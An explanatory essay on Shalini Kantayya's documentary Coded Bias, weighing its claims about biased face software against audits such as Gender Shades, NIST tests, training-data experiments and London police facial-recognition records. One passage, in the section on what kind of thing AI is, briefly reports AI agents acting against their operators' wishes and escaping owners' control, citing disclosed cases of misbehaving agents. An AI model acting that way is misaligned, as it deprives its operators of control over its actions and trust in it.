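# Coded Bias: Shalini Kantayya's Case on Algorithmic Harm and Accountability

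## The film and its argument

*Coded Bias* is a 2020 documentary by Shalini Kantayya about discrimination in software that recognizes faces, sorts job applicants, scores borrowers and advises judges. It runs about 86 minutes and follows Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, from a class project that went wrong to testimony before the US Congress. Kantayya combines her story with interviews with scholars, journalists and campaigners, and scenes with people affected by such software, including a teacher in Houston and a 14-year-old boy in London.

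Kantayya had no training in data science, and her previous feature, *Catching the Sun*, was about clean energy. She came to the subject through a TED talk by Buolamwini and *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a 2016 book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and for a while her working title was *Racist Robots*, according to PBS's *“Coded Bias” Explores Blurring of Real and Imagined Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Kantayya's *When the Future Is Now*, an essay she wrote during the research, describes a cafeteria table of machine-learning experts, all of them men. Most of the experts in the finished film are women. In TNW's *Coded Bias director Shalini Kantayya* (2021), she said she had not planned this, but her reading kept leading her back to them. She also said she did not know she had a film until Buolamwini testified. The film premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2020. PBS broadcast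 it on March 22, 2021, and Netflix released it two weeks later.

The film's best-known image, Buolamwini in a white mask, comes from its opening scene. For a course in which students build something inspired by science fiction, she made the Aspire Mirror, which was supposed to lay a lion's face, or Serena Williams's, over her reflection. Its face-tracking software had trouble detecting her dark-skinned face until she put on the mask. She first wondered whether the lighting or the camera angle was to blame. One face and one program could not settle the question, so she looked at the photo collections that developers use, found that many held mostly men and mostly lighter-skinned people, and then tried other companies' products.

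The mirror failed at face detection, which is finding a face in a picture. Buolamwini later tested gender classification, in which software labels a face as male or female without identifying the person. Police and landlords use facial recognition, which compares a face with stored faces to confirm or find out who the person is. Kantayya moves quickly between these three tasks, and people often call all of them facial recognition. But a program can do one well and another badly, so a result for one does not automatically apply to the others.

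### Recipes and data

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist of technology, explains machine learning in the film. She says there are two ways to program a computer. One is like a recipe, in which the programmer tells the machine each step to take. The other is to feed it large amounts of data, from which it learns to classify. She says the second method caught on late because there was not enough data until billions of people went online and companies such as Google and Facebook held large amounts of the data they generated.

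Take a program that has to find faces. A recipe would need someone to write down what a face looks like in light and dark dots, for every angle and every kind of light. With machine learning, developers instead collect thousands of pictures, some with faces and some without, and label each one. These examples are the training data. The program begins with a great many adjustable numbers. It uses them to guess whether a picture contains a face, compares the guess with the label, and shifts the numbers a little so that the error shrinks. After enough rounds the guesses are good. What the developers then have is a long list of numbers and no written rules, which is why Tufekci calls the result a black box even to its programmers: they can see what goes in and what comes out, but not the reasons. (A system may also be a black box for a duller reason, namely that its owner keeps the workings secret.)

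Developers test the program on a benchmark, a fixed set of examples with known answers. A single overall score can hide poor results for one group. Suppose a benchmark holds 900 lighter-skinned faces and 100 darker-skinned ones, and the program gets 1 percent of the lighter faces wrong and 30 percent of the darker ones. That makes 9 + 30 = 39 mistakes in 1,000, or an accuracy of 96.1 percent, even though the program fails on nearly a third of the darker faces. An audit, a test that compares a system's results across groups of people and is often run by outsiders, would show the difference. *Gender Shades*, the study that grew out of Buolamwini's MIT thesis, was such an audit. Group size also matters during training, because a program trained only to reduce its total error gains little by getting better at a small group.

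Evaluating police use requires two more measures, which are easy to confuse. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 passersby, 10 of whom are on a watchlist. The system correctly flags 9 of those 10 and mistakenly flags 10 of the other 9,990. The false positive rate is the share of people not on the list whom the system flags, here 10 out of 9,990, or 0.1 percent. The share of wrong flags is the share of flagged people who are not on the list, here 10 out of 19, or 53 percent. In the film, the British campaign group Big Brother Watch reports that 98 percent of police matches picked out an innocent person, which is a share of wrong flags.

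### Five steps

Kantayya never sets her argument out as a list, but it has a definite order, and particular people carry each part of it:

1. Data record past discrimination, so software that learns from them repeats it (Buolamwini, O'Neil).
2. A small, homogeneous group decided what AI was, and builders put their own biases into it (the data journalist Meredith Broussard).
3. The people who own the code score the people who do not, without explanation or appeal (O'Neil).
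4. Accurate systems do harm as well, because they enable surveillance (Buolamwini, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch).
5. Governments must therefore regulate this software (nearly everyone).

Buolamwini states the claim about data most briefly when she says that "data is destiny" and that the past "dwells within our algorithms." O'Neil describes an algorithm as a use of historical information to predict the future, and machine learning as a way to score how likely a person is to repay a loan or lose a job. The film does not separate two mechanisms. A face detector may fail on dark skin because its training data contained few dark faces, and adding more may fix it. But if a hiring program marks women down because a company used to hire men, more of the same records would not help. The records may be perfectly accurate, and the problem is the past hiring they describe. A related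 fault arises when developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that replaces the one that matters, such as medical spending in place of illness.

Kantayya's evidence is firmest for this part of the argument because it rests on measurements by Buolamwini and her colleagues. Deborah Raji, then an undergraduate at the University of Toronto, appears as Buolamwini's collaborator on a follow-up audit that included Amazon. Beyond the audits, the film offers news clips about hiring, hospitals and courts, which refer to evidence but present little of it. The audits also did not measure the cause that Buolamwini gives. According to the *Coded Bias* *Educational Discussion Guide* (2020), the photo collections that turned out to be up to 80 percent lighter-skinned were ones that developers used to test face software. A skewed benchmark explains how a company could miss a fault, but it does not show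 which pictures the company used for training.

Broussard traces AI to a 1956 meeting at the Dartmouth College mathematics department. Perhaps a hundred people in the world worked on the subject then, she says, and those in the room got to decide what the field was. One faction held that a machine could demonstrate intelligence by playing games, especially chess. The film then shows Garry Kasparov losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, a victory that this definition of intelligence had made into a goal. According to this part of the film, intelligence is much more than playing games, ideas about technology that seem normal came from a very small and homogeneous group, and people embed their unconscious biases in what they make.

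The history supports the first half of this claim better than the second. It is quite believable that a few mathematicians who liked chess passed that interest on to the field, but the Dartmouth story doesn't show how a builder's prejudice gets into a face detector. A more modest version of the claim holds up better, which is that a team whose own faces all work with the software has little occasion to discover that other faces do not. On this reading, the bias lies in what the builders thought worth checking. This is close to what Buolamwini means by the "coded gaze," her term for the priorities and prejudices of those who shape technology, as they appear in what it does. The film's best evidence for this version is that IBM repeated her test after seeing her results and then improved its product. "The laws of physics" had not changed, she remarks; the company had made the problem a priority.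 As for who the builders are, the *Coded Bias* guide reports that in 2019 women held on average slightly more than 20 percent of technical jobs at Facebook, Google, Apple and Microsoft.

O'Neil shifts the film's subject from error to power. She says her biggest worry about AI is "who owns the code." A credit card company can use its software to assess applicants, who have no equivalent tool to use on the company. People suffer what she calls algorithmic harm when an automated score or decision deprives them of liberty, money, work or standing, and nobody tells them what has happened or gives them a way to appeal. The film's evidence is testimony from people such as Daniel Santos, a Houston teacher with a file full of excellent evaluations, who describes how a partly secret formula rated him a bad teacher. A few such stories cannot establish how common the experience is, but O'Neil's complaint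 does not depend on that, because Santos would have been owed an explanation even if the score had been right.

Among the film's other interviewees, political scientist Virginia Eubanks adds that the most invasive tools reach poor communities first. Amy Webb, a technology forecaster, says that nine companies, six American and three Chinese, are building the future of AI, and she doubts that the American ones are building it for the public good. Safiya Noble, a scholar of information studies at UCLA, proposes judging an algorithm by its outcomes, which matters most when outsiders can't examine how it works.

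Unlike the claims about error, the claim about accurate systems could not be proved or refuted by any measurement. "Even if I'm perfectly classified, that just enables surveillance," Buolamwini says. Carlo's scenes in London make the same point. Police scan faces from a van, and the fear is that they will one day do so through Britain's roughly 6 million CCTV cameras. Kantayya told PBS that the scene that moves her every time is the one in which officers stop and search the 14-year-old after a false match. It is hard to watch, but it is evidence for the claims about error, because a better system would have let the boy walk on. The argument about surveillance gets better support from a scene in which a man pulls his jacket up over his face as he passes the cameras. Officers stop him and fine him, which they could have done however accurate the software was.

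Buolamwini concludes from all this that "We need laws." Kantayya agrees, and told TNW that she wants the United States to pause facial recognition, pass a data protection law like the European Union's, and adopt O'Neil's idea of an "FDA for algorithms." The film supports the conclusion with the congressional hearing, news of city bans on facial recognition, and the case of a Brooklyn landlord who dropped plans to install it after his tenants objected. These examples show that regulation is possible and that protest sometimes works, but they don't settle which law the argument calls for. Testing and better data would address unequal error, while secrecy calls for giving people reasons for decisions and a way to appeal them. But no amount of testing would answer Carlo's objection, and a rule that only required equal accuracy for all faces would give the police a better tool for doing what she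 opposes. Kantayya's speakers want all of these remedies, but the film never explains which premise supports which remedy.

Timnit Gebru's role in the film is less clear than the others'. She co-wrote *Gender Shades* with Buolamwini, so her work underlies the measurements. Shelby (2021), in *Documentary Review*, lists her among the film's contributors, and Vice's *‘Coded Bias’ Is the Most Important Film About AI You Can Watch* notes that she "appears in the film." Yet the guide omits her from its list of people in the film. The captions of PBS's *Coded Bias* do not name speakers, and no line in them is recognizably hers, so she says very little on screen, if anything. Her conflict with Google is better known, but it came too late for Kantayya to include. The company fired her in late 2020 after she co-wrote a paper critical of large language models.

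### The mortgage example

Noble's example of judging by outcomes is the American mortgage crisis of 2008. Lenders looked for people who fit a particular profile for subprime mortgages, which are high-cost loans for borrowers with weak credit. Wall Street bet that these borrowers would default, and foreclosure then wiped out their wealth. Noble calls this "an algorithmic game" and says it caused the largest loss of Black wealth in US history.

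The example shows that a financial system can do enormous and racially unequal damage while the people it harms see almost nothing of how it works. The algorithms' contribution is less clear. Loan officers who steered Black customers toward bad loans could have produced the same outcome without software. So could sales commissions, or the fact that a family with most of its savings in a house loses most of its savings when it loses the house. Isolating the software's effect would require comparing borrowers with the same finances whose loans did and did not pass through it, or rerunning the decisions with a different formula. Noble does neither in the film. Shelby goes further than Noble and writes that algorithms drove the crisis.

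Drawing on O'Neil's book, the guide adds that banks used algorithms to score the people they targeted, set rates that borrowers later could not pay, and bundle the loans into investments. By this account, software was involved at nearly every stage, but that doesn't show how differently the crisis would have gone without it. O'Neil, who took a job at a hedge fund in 2006, also says in the film that the risk models "had been built explicitly to be wrong." If so, the crisis is a poor example of software unintentionally absorbing old prejudice from data. It supports her claim about power much better, since the models were tools and somebody chose their purpose.

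### What kind of thing AI is

Early in the film, Broussard dismisses the Terminator, C-3PO and the other robots "that take over the world and start to think like human beings" as "totally imaginary." The AI that exists is narrow AI, software for one kind of task, and she calls it "just math." This supports the film's argument about accountability, because if a machine has no mind, it has no authority, and whoever deployed it has to answer for the result. Kantayya has described her own interest in similar terms, telling Prism (2020) that she wanted to separate what is real from "sheer magical thinking about the future."

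Kantayya's film is less strict about this than Broussard is. An AI voice narrates parts of it, starting with real output from Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that trolls taught to post racist abuse in 2016, and moving on to lines that Kantayya scripted for an actor, with HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* as the model. TNW reports that about half of the narration is transcript and half is scripted. "Trust me," the voice says near the end. "What could go wrong?" A viewer could understandably conclude that the AI has plans.

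Broussard's account fairly described the systems in the film, but it no longer describes AI well. Companies now sell agents, programs that take a goal and carry out many steps toward it by themselves, and these finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are no longer "narrow", and although they are still "just math", that phrase fits any program, including a dangerous one, so it doesn't rule anything out. Machines have not taken over the world, and people still dispute whether any of them thinks like a human being, but software that acts against its operator's wishes is no longer imaginary. Fortune reported in October 2026, in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...", that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving.

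The film has little to offer on that problem. Its closing example illustrates the opposite danger, a machine that follows its programming too closely. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a warning of an American nuclear attack and did not pass it on, whereas an automated system would have retaliated as programmed.

Tufekci's question holds up better. The film asks what the powerful will do to us with AI, rather than what AI will do to us on its own. The line is almost certainly hers, since the Berkman Klein Center's *How Do We Build Systems Of Trust Online?* (2020) quotes her saying nearly the same thing. Her argument does not depend on thinking machines being impossible. In an earlier TED talk, *We’re Building a Dystopia Just to Make People Click on Ads*, she allowed that robots run amok might be worth considering but called them "a distant threat." She saw a nearer threat in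 people in power using AI to control and manipulate others.

Tufekci's example in the film involves hardly any AI. In 2010 Facebook showed an election-day message to 61 million users. Some also saw small photographs of friends who had clicked that they had voted, and adding these photographs just once sent an extra 300,000 people to the polls. Tufekci compares this with the roughly 100,000 votes that decided the 2016 presidential election. The comparison is loose, because 300,000 voters spread across a country do not all favor one candidate or live in the states that matter. She is assuming that Facebook would choose whom to nudge. But whatever the size of the effect, nobody outside the company would have known about the experiment if Facebook had not disclosed it.

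In a later interview, GZERO Media's *Talking AI*, Tufekci said that discussion of AI overlooked how it lets people do certain things more cheaply and at scale. An agent that does a day's skilled work fits that worry more closely than anything in the film, because its owner can do more to other people with the help of fewer. In asking how the powerful will use AI, Tufekci assumes that they control what they own. When an agent escapes that control, as in OpenAI's cases, someone also has to ask what the agent will do on its own.

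## Controlled tests of face software and the causes of its errors

### Gender Shades

The photo collections that developers used were too skewed toward lighter skin to test commercial products fairly. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) reported that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of IJB-A, a US government collection, and 86.2 percent of Adience, a common test for gender classification. So they built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, the portraits are public, and the countries' populations are near opposite ends of the world's range of skin color.

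Three people, including the two authors, labeled the portraits, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each person's type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step measure doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The authors preferred skin type to race because racial categories vary by country and people who call themselves Black in the United States have skin of many shades. They used the only two gender labels the products offered and assigned them based on names, titles and appearance.

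In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives the percentage of each group that the software mislabeled.

| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

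IBM's overall accuracy was 87.9 percent, which sounds tolerable. But its software got about 94 of the 270 darker-skinned women wrong, and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. (The paper formally defines its error rate as the share of the faces given a label that did not belong there. The group figures only average out to the overall one if they are shares of each group, which is how nearly everyone has read them.)

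The highest error rate for any of the four groups is therefore 34.7 percent. A figure of 47 percent from the same study also circulates. Buolamwini (2019) gave it to Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*. It covers women of a single skin type instead of pooling three types, so it is based on fewer faces. The testimony also gives the error rate for lighter-skinned men as .08 percent, while the paper gives 0.8 percent.

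One weakness of the benchmark is that skin type nearly coincides with continent. About 86 percent of the African members were darker-skinned and 97 percent of the Europeans lighter-skinned, and the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the members' skin varied most. Darker-skinned women again had the highest error rates, at 23.8 percent for Microsoft, 36.0 for Face++ and 33.1 for IBM, and Microsoft's software made no mistakes on anyone else. Picture quality is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the disparity, although the South African comparison includes only about 27 lighter-skinned women. The comparison also does not separate skin color from other differences between African and European faces.

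### The second audit and Amazon's objections

The three companies received a copy of the paper, with their names removed, on December 19, 2017. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ took about half a year. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percent at Microsoft, from 34.5 to 4.1 percent at Face++, and from 34.7 to 17.0 percent at IBM. They also added two companies to the test. Amazon's software mislabeled 31.4 percent of the darker-skinned women, and that of Kairos, a smaller American firm, mislabeled 22.5 percent. Neither mislabeled any of the lighter-skinned men.

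The study shows that large improvements were possible within months. Public embarrassment appears to have prompted them, but a commentary in Communications of the ACM noted that the study does not prove that the first audit caused them, and nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017. The audit also could not catch the failure that started the inquiry, because it did not count faces that the software failed to detect.

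IBM had published a much lower error rate for its new version, about 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women. It had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 percent, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer.

Amazon, which had sold its product Rekognition to police forces, responded to the audit the next day. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud division, called the research misleading. He mainly objected that the audit tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, but drew conclusions about facial recognition, which uses different technology and training data. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, agreed, calling the two "as different as apple trees and apple sauce" in its *Note to Press* (2019).

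Amazon was right on this point, because a result for facial analysis need not hold for facial recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru had left detection and identification to future work. Buolamwini argued in her testimony that a two-way guess is right half the time by chance, while a program that searches thousands or millions of faces has far more ways to go wrong. That is a good reason to test facial recognition, but it doesn't replace testing. She also argued that lawmakers should cover facial analysis, since employers and shops can use it to do harm without identifying anyone.

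Wood also wrote that the researchers had used an outdated version, because Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. Raji and Buolamwini had indeed tested the earlier August version, but it was on sale at the time. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested the software on photographs of 80 celebrities in October 2019 and found it far better. The gap between Amazon's best and worst groups in gender classification was half a percentage point, or two pictures out of 400. The test came too late to show whether Amazon had fixed the problem before or after the publicity.

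Wood's objection about confidence is harder to judge. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer, and Wood said that results were much different at the recommended level. IBM's two figures show how much difference a threshold can make. But a threshold works by withholding doubtful answers, and in *Gender Shades* IBM's confidence scores were lowest for darker-skinned women. A developer who followed the advice would get fewer wrong answers about these women, but also fewer answers overall about them. The 99 percent threshold that Wood describes as documented is, in any case, advice to police using facial recognition.

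Amazon reported two tests of its own. In the first, it classified 12,000 faces from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. In the second, it compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and found no false matches at 99 percent confidence. Amazon's post gives no error rates for the first test and does not compare Black women with Black men or white women, where the audit had found the problem. It also omits how many true matches the software missed in the second test at that strict setting.

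A group of 26 researchers sided with the auditors in an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, they included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division. Wood had stressed that a match should be only one element in a decision made by people. In the letter, quoted in VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*, the researchers warned of "automation bias", the tendency to believe a machine's decision is more correct than it is.

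In the 2019 celebrity test, the companies' improvement looked narrower than it had in the second audit. Clarifai, which no one had audited publicly before, still had a 19.1-point accuracy gap on gender. Microsoft's and Amazon's gender gaps had almost vanished, but when Raji and colleagues had the same products estimate age, they were about 29 points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for the best group. Each group had only 20 celebrities, so the age result may partly reflect the particular women tested. Still, it suggests that the companies fixed gender classification, where auditors had embarrassed them, but not the related task of estimating age.

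### Tests of facial recognition

At the end of 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 recognition algorithms, a majority of the industry. Many of them mistook two different people for the same person more often when both were Black or Asian. In one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, the false positive rate for these groups was often 10 to 100 times the rate for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Black women frequently had the highest rates. Amazon's Rekognition was not among the algorithms, and AWS had explained that outsiders could not download it for testing. The study therefore confirmed the general concern of Amazon's critics, who had lacked such evidence, but it did not settle their claims about Amazon.

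A ratio like this can mislead without the underlying rate. If a program confuses one pair of white faces in a million and one pair of Black faces in 10,000, the second rate is a hundred times the first, yet hardly anyone will notice when unlocking a phone. But a police search compares one picture with a whole database, so small chances of error add up. NIST also tested such searches and found that a few of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. Large gaps are therefore avoidable, even if many products have them.

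In 2025, British police were still using face recognition software with large racial gaps in its error rates. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software that searches the Police National Database, and the Home Office released the results that December. At a lower match setting, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly produced a match 0.04 percent of the time for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The rate was 0.4 percent for Black men and 9.9 percent for Black women. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

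The size of the gap depends heavily on which product the police use and how strictly they set it. The best algorithms of 2019 did better than the software British police were using in 2025.

### Is the data to blame?

IBM and Microsoft both credited better training data for their improvement after the first audit, which fits the film's claim that "data is destiny." But neither company let outsiders see what else it had changed. Buolamwini was more cautious in her testimony to Congress than in the film, saying that nobody could assume more inclusive data would by itself close the gaps, since all three companies' software still performed worst on darker-skinned women after the updates.

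Collecting more faces also raises a problem of consent. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reports that IBM's exchanges with Buolamwini informed a new database of a million images for analyzing the diversity of faces. IBM took the pictures from Flickr, and Raji and colleagues point out that neither the people who uploaded them nor the people in them had agreed to their use in a facial recognition dataset.

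The simplest data explanation is that programs trained mostly on light-skinned faces make more errors on dark-skinned ones. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues tested this directly in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). They did the work at IBM, one of the audited companies, and thanked Buolamwini for comments. They assembled 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments and used IBM's classifier as of August 2018, which labeled 82.5 percent of the darker-skinned women correctly and at least 98.5 percent of every other group. Then they changed the brightness of the skin in each picture and kept the other features fixed. If dark skin caused the errors, lightening it should have removed them.

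Changing skin tone in the photos rarely changed whether the classifier labeled a woman correctly. Of 212 darker-skinned women, 5 received the right label only after a simple method lightened their skin, and 9 only after a more realistic method did. Darkening the skin in photos of 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with the simple method and two with the realistic one. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. That is a little too strong, because the classifier originally mislabeled fewer than 40 of the 212 darker-skinned women, so the realistic method corrected roughly a quarter of the mistakes.

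Hair length seemed a more likely cause, because most of the mislabeled women had short hair. The classifier correctly labeled 92 percent of darker-skinned women with long hair and 75 percent of those with short hair. But when the researchers cropped the hair out and used other classifiers, the gap between darker- and lighter-skinned women remained. They then trained their own classifier on photographs of celebrities and looked for the smallest parts of a face that were enough to produce the label "female." These were lips, eyes and cheeks, often with makeup. A classifier trained on celebrities may well do badly on a member of parliament with short hair and no lipstick, and worse if few of the celebrities were African. Muthukumar and colleagues had hoped to avoid the need for diverse training data by making a classifier ignore skin color, but they ended up recommending more diverse data, with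 people from more professions and income levels as well as more ethnic groups.

Skin color may matter more earlier, when a camera takes the picture. In her testimony, Buolamwini cited a government-backed study of 11 commercial recognition systems in which skin reflectance affected accuracy more than any other factor examined. Muthukumar and colleagues altered finished portraits, so they could not detect errors introduced by the camera. Default camera settings often favor light skin, and a badly exposed photograph loses detail before any classifier processes it.

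Two later experiments trained programs on different collections of faces, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial product. In *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020) trained several kinds of neural network on FairFace, a collection balanced by race, and again on UTKFace, which they describe as skewed. Tested on the same pictures, the networks correctly classified the gender of 74.9 percent of Black women on average after the balanced training and 60.6 percent after the skewed training. The researchers take this as evidence that imbalance widens the gap in accuracy between groups.

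Krishnan and colleagues' own figures support a narrower conclusion, that the gap between men and women widened. Accuracy for white women also fell, from 85.2 to 70.0 percent, so the gap between Black and white women stayed at about ten points. The skewed collection was less than an eighth the size of the balanced one, and 59 percent of its faces were male, but Black women made up 11 percent of it, compared with 7 percent of the balanced one. The researchers suspect that differences in face shape explain the remaining errors, because a program that grouped faces by 68 measured points put most Black faces together, though this grouping does not show that shape caused the errors.

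Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, got a more encouraging result with a collection of pictures they balanced jointly by age, race and gender. A network trained on the UTKFace collection recognized 83.0 percent of white women as women and 55.0 percent of Black women, a gap of 28 points. Training on FairFace cut the gap to 14 points, and training on the new collection cut it to 6. Most of the improvement came from Black women's rate rising to 72.1 percent, but white women's rate also fell to 78.5 percent. The rate for Black men fell from 92.5 percent with UTKFace to 73.5 percent with the new collection. Bahiru and colleagues split each collection into its own training and test pictures, so the three networks were apparently tested on different pictures. All three were also far less accurate than the products Microsoft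 and Amazon were selling by 2019.

This evidence gives reasonable support to the explanation that training data causes the errors, though the link is less simple than the film suggests. The choice of training pictures changes who gets misclassified. But balancing the pictures by race alone did not make the software as accurate for Black women as for other groups in either experiment, and nobody has shown that it would in a commercial system.

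NIST also found that many algorithms had high false positive rates for East Asian faces, but some developed in Asia did not. Buolamwini and Gebru had included Face++, a Chinese company's software, because earlier research suggested that recognition software does better on the population where its developers work. Their benchmark could not test this for Face++, since none of its six countries was in East Asia. The likely reason for the pattern NIST found is that Asian developers train on more Asian faces. But they also employ more Asian engineers, so the pattern fits the film's other explanation just as well.

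### Do the builders matter?

Separating the effects of biased programmers from those of biased data requires varying the programmers and the data independently. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) did this in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, an experiment in which about 400 AI engineers each wrote a program to predict people's math performance. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the training data, the engineers' incentives, and whether the engineers received reminders or technical advice about bias. They then checked 8.2 million predictions against the actual performance of 20,000 people, and altered some of the inputs to see whether the programs discriminated.

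Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Unexpectedly, about a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who received it worked harder and responded more to incentives. The researchers found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on a test of unconscious bias about gender and careers.

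This result counts against the film's claim, based on its account of Dartmouth, that people embed their unconscious biases in what they make. The task was predicting math scores, not recognizing faces, but no comparable experiment supports the claim for face software. One result did favor mixed teams. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of programs from different groups improved accuracy. A company would get this benefit only by combining its engineers' separate attempts, not by hiring a more varied team to write one program together.

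The experiment leaves open the more modest claim that builders overlook faults that do not affect them. Cowgill and colleagues chose the task, supplied the data and decided which groups to compare, but in a company the builders make those choices. The documentation for the three products tested in *Gender Shades* gave no accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks, let alone figures for darker-skinned women.

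## Records of algorithms in use by police, courts, employers, hospitals and lenders

Laboratory error rates omit much of what determines whether software hurts anyone, such as whom it is used on, how strict its settings are and what people do with its results. Only records of actual use cover these things, and they are scarce. Kantayya told Huck magazine that she had to film police surveillance in Europe because no American law would have let her see it. The London police cameras remain the best documented of her cases.

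### Police cameras in London

The film's figure of 98 percent comes from a 2018 Big Brother Watch report on the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition, which had produced 102 wrong matches and two correct ones. The figure is the share of matches that were wrong, which can be high even when the false positive rate is low. If 100,000 people walk past and the system wrongly flags 100 of them (0.1 percent) and correctly flags two wanted people, 98 percent of its matches are wrong.

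An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know what share of flags are wrong, and in the early trials that share was high enough to justify doubt. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, who observed six later trials for the Met, reported in 2019 that they could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct.

The figures have since changed greatly. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* gives 962 arrests and 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. If each arrest began with a correct alert, at most about 1 percent of the alerts were wrong. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives 12 false alerts for the calendar year 2025. These are the force's own counts, but they would have to be very inaccurate for the film's number to still hold.

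The share of facial recognition alerts that are wrong depends heavily on who walks past the cameras. In a trial at London stations, the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That means 100 percent of alerts were wrong, even though the false positive rate, about 0.0003 percent, was the same as the Met's.

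Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts were for Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what proportion of the people scanned were Black. About 13.5 percent of Londoners are Black, and at that rate chance would almost never produce eight out of 10. The Met sends its cameras to crime hotspots, where the proportion may be much higher, but even at 40 percent, chance would produce a result this lopsided only about once in 80 times. Biased software is one possible cause, and the watchlist is another. Software most easily confuses people who look alike, so a watchlist with many Black faces will produce more false alerts for Black passersby even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

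The Met says that officers did not stop four of the 10 people and spoke to the other six for under five minutes. Four plainclothes officers searched and fingerprinted the boy in the film, and took 10 or 15 minutes to establish that he was the wrong person.

Something similar happened in February 2024 to Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, when a camera near London Bridge matched him with his brother. According to Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the officers doubted the match but still made him prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The Met later agreed to pay him a settlement. Mistaking a man for his brother is an understandable error, and most of the harm came from what the officers did next. Under the Met's current policy, an alert alone is not sufficient grounds for arrest,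 search or detention.

In the film, Big Brother Watch says the police had no legal basis for using facial recognition. The Court of Appeal partly agreed in 2020, in a case Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police. It found that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias.

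Thompson and Silkie Carlo lost their challenge to the policy the Met adopted in September 2024. On April 21, 2026, the High Court ruled that the policy sets clear enough limits. It allows cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and critical infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear. But according to the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the claimants had accepted that the police may use the technology in principle, and did not argue that its use was disproportionate or that the Met had breached its equality duty. So the judges did not decide whether the cameras' benefits justify the intrusion, and left the question of racial bias largely open. Big Brother Watch is seeking support for an appeal (*Facial recognition fight support the appeal*).

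Carlo's fear that the cameras would spread looks better founded than the 98 percent figure. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, the Met mounted cameras on street furniture such as lampposts instead of a van. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The article also reports plans for such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* adds that crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the year before. Without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. Big Brother Watch (2026) reported that 100 officers were trying out handheld face scanners on London's streets in November 2026.

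Accurate alerts also lead the police to people who have done nothing wrong that day. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, the Met stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The other 27 stops are the kind of surveillance the film objects to, though many people will think the three breaches justified them.

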